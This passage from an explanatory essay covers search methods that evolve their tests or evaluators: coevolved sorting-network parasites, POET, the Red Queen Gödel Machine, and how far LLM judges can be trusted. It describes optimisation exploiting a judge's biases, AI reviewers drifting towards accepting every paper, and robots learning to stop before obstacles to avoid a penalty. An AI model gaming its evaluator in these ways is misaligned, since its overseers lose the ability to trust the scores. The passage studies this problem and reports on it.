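| C (a new child) | – | 80 | 50 | 65% |

If the search ranks agents by the last column, C comes last, even though it ties with A and beats B on the questions that all three answered. Every later child would have the same disadvantage, so the search would keep breeding from A and B because their test was easier.

The engineer could run every old agent on the new questions. That takes 200 more answers for A and B, but 177,300 for an archive the size of ASI-ARCH's. Deleting the old scores requires no new answers at first, but the search then has to find its good candidates again.

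A third option is to use the shared questions to estimate how much harder the new ones are. The calculation converts each success rate p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

C's log-odds are 1.39 on the shared questions and 0 on the new ones, so the new questions are harder by 1.39. B's log-odds on the shared questions are 0.85. Subtracting 1.39 gives −0.54 on the new questions, a success rate of 37%. B would score about 53% on the whole new test, well below C's 65%, and the same method puts A level with C. The Epoch Capabilities Index links its benchmarks in a similar way.

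The estimate assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for every agent. If an edit made C unusually good at them, the gap would look too small and B's estimate would be too high, so several agents should take both tests. The link is also noisy, since if two agents differ on 20 of the 100 shared questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The search has also already selected A and B partly for lucky answers to the shared questions, which inflates their scores relative to a new child's.

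### Tests that evolve

Coevolution revises the test continuously by evolving the test cases along with the candidates. Hillis (1990) applied it to sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list in as few steps as possible.

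To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last step, it still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of zeros and ones, and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A random test will usually miss this flaw, but testing the network on 1, 1, 0 will always reveal it.

Hillis wanted to evolve a short network for sorting 16 numbers. The best one known had 60 steps, and he started his population with the 32 steps that most of the good networks begin with. With random tests, the search ran for up to 5,000 generations on 65,536 networks, and its best result had 65 steps. After the first few generations, nearly every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

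Hillis then evolved a second population, of "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exploited it spread, and the flaw became a disadvantage. This search found a 61-step network. Hillis reports only the best result of each method, and the runs with parasites could continue for tens of thousands of generations. The longer runs probably helped, but the runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, so more time alone might not have improved them much.

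Coevolution can also fail by cycling, where each generation beats the one before but there is no overall progress. If a population plays only rock, its opponents evolve to play paper, then scissors beats paper, and then rock beats scissors. Each change improves the score against current opponents, but after three changes the population is back to playing rock.

The other common failure is for one side to get too far ahead of the other. If the parasites become so hard that every network fails every list, all the networks score the same, and so do all the parasites. Selection then can't favor any individual over another on either side, and both populations drift. One remedy is to give a parasite the most credit for defeating some of the networks and less for defeating all of them.

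Keeping old opponents helps prevent cycling. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat a growing history of opponents, and Sakana AI's summary of the work reports that the strategies became more general over time. However, evaluation takes longer as the history grows. If every new champion faces all the earlier ones, 100 generations require 4,950 pairings, compared with 99 if each faces only its predecessor.

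### Tasks that the search invents

Hillis's parasites changed the lists, but the task was always sorting. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also creates new tasks during the search. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and pairs each course with a neural network that learns to walk it. The first course is flat, but once a network scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.

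POET keeps a new course only if its starting network scores between 50 and 300 on it. Below 50, the course is still too hard to learn from, and above 300, it is too easy to teach much. This keeps starting scores away from the bottom and top of the range, at least when a course enters the population. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230. POET also tries each network on the other courses and transfers it to any course where it outperforms the current network.

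In POET, one network learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees. Its copy, training on a course with small stumps, eventually learned to stand up and jump, and POET transferred that copy back to the flat course. After further training there, the copy scored 349, while the original network reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

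They also took three courses that POET had solved and trained new networks directly on them. In five attempts at each course, these networks scored no higher than 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the robots learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. Gradually increasing the difficulty towards a chosen course, with as much computation as POET had used, worked fairly well for the easiest category but not for the two harder ones. These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose only courses it had already solved. A fairer test would also include courses chosen in advance, some of which POET might never reach.

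People wrote POET's formula for rewarding walking and its list of possible obstacles. Neither changed during the run, so a course could never require the robot to open a door or learn arithmetic.

Clune (2019) went much further in *AI-GAs*, proposing an AI-generating algorithm that would produce general AI largely by itself. It would search for architectures, search for learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune, who worked on POET, considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

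An environment generator needs a fitness metric too, and Clune writes that he doesn't know what it should be. His most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if agents can learn in it and agents trained in earlier environments learn faster than beginners. An environment that beginners master in 1,000 steps and experienced agents master in 200 would score well. A world of random noise would score badly because no agent could learn anything there. But a long series of puzzles about an imaginary physics could also score well, and Clune leaves open how to make the environments relevant to the real world.

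### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the evaluator part of what evolves. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Each candidate is a codebase containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade the results, and an agent that edits the code. The program chooses parents by the Huxley-Gödel rule, which pools the results of an agent's descendants.

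The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every candidate. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

The comparison allows for luck by using a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results so far. An evaluator that got 8 out of 10 right has an estimate of about 53%, and one that got 70 out of 100 right has an estimate of about 62%, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

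After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the papers or code the candidates produced, and the new evaluator grades them only when the search returns to those candidates. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, so total regrading is at most about twice the number of evaluations in the run. The deletion is necessary because without it, the order of the candidates hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher), so the new evaluator had little influence.

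Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a search that used the Huxley-Gödel rule and fixed evaluators:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Share of 28 held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | Share of 166 held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing research papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
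| Writing olympiad proofs | Mean mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Designing rewards for a robot | Greatest height of the robot's body in a jump | 0.31 m | 0.37 m |

The coding leads are small, at two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, although the Polyglot search also used fewer tokens. There is also reason to doubt that the evolving reviewer produced the DeepSWE lead. The search replaced its code reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, and those three replacements accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged during the run, so their verdicts could hardly have guided selection. The winning coder may have benefited instead from changes to code it shared with the reviewer, which made up 83% of the accepted code changes.

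The paper-writing result is much larger. Even without the reviewer that evolved in the same run, average acceptance rises from 25.7% to 42.0%. But the other judges are also AI systems, and no person read the papers to see whether they were better.

In proof writing, the two methods had both scored 3.73 after similar amounts of computation. The fixed-evaluator search then stopped improving, while the Red Queen search reached 4.33. But one of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03, against 4.08 for a system designed by people. The prover also earned full marks less often than that system, 48% of the time against 55%.

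The robot experiment changed the tasks but not the evaluator. During the search, agents designed rewards for walking, and the Red Queen version gradually added obstacles. The resulting agents then had to design rewards for jumping. All five Red Queen searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five for the fixed version. Five searches per method are too few to establish whether revising the tasks helps with something the search never selected for, but this is the only comparison in the table that tests it.

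### How far can an engineer trust an LLM judge?

LLM judges are attractive as adjustable metrics because changing one may only require a new prompt. ASI-ARCH gave a third of its fitness score to such a judge. How well LLM judges agree with people depends heavily on the task and the prompt. Iacob and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 100 held-out papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. The AI reviewers made the same decision as the humans 63% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test on 548 proofs, the team's best AI grader gave the same mark as human graders 67% of the time.

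Those figures average over mistakes in both directions, but selection favours candidates that benefit from a consistent mistake. Iacob and colleagues list several from earlier research. The order of answers can sway judges, who also tend to prefer longer answers and text they wrote themselves, even when it is worse. AI reviewers of papers also lean towards acceptance and favour prestigious authors.

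Keeping the metric fixed can badly undermine a search. By the end of one run with a fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writing program's validation papers were accepted, far above the rate for human papers. The reviewer could no longer distinguish between candidates, and its acceptances were not convincing evidence that all 75 papers were good.

Replacing the judge helps only if something other than the candidates determines which judge is better. Suppose a reviewer overrates confident prose. Selection makes the writers more confident, and if the engineer then picks the new reviewer that agrees best with past decisions, it will probably have the same weakness. Scores and agreement would both rise without the papers improving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, therefore check their metric against ground truth as they evolve it. They build it from small detectors, each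 for one kind of fault, which also makes it easier to see what a revision has changed.

An anchor doesn't fully prevent this drift, because its cases may differ from what the search produces. Iacob and colleagues' anchor consisted of papers written by people. The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that agreed with human decisions on 88% of them, the best result, yet it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

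To correct this, the Red Queen search collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI ones, and it agreed with 80% of human decisions. Iacob and colleagues call it equally stringent on both. The acceptance rates are similar, but nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved to pass. The reward treated every collected paper as one to reject, so it would have penalised a reviewer for accepting a good one.

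Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to the standard of quality it encodes. Revising the metric therefore shifts the problem of specifying the goal to the anchor. Hillis could let his tests evolve freely because everybody agrees on what a sorted list is. To evolve an evaluator of general intelligence in the same way, an engineer would need a set of systems already ranked correctly by general intelligence, and producing that ranking is as hard as writing the metric.
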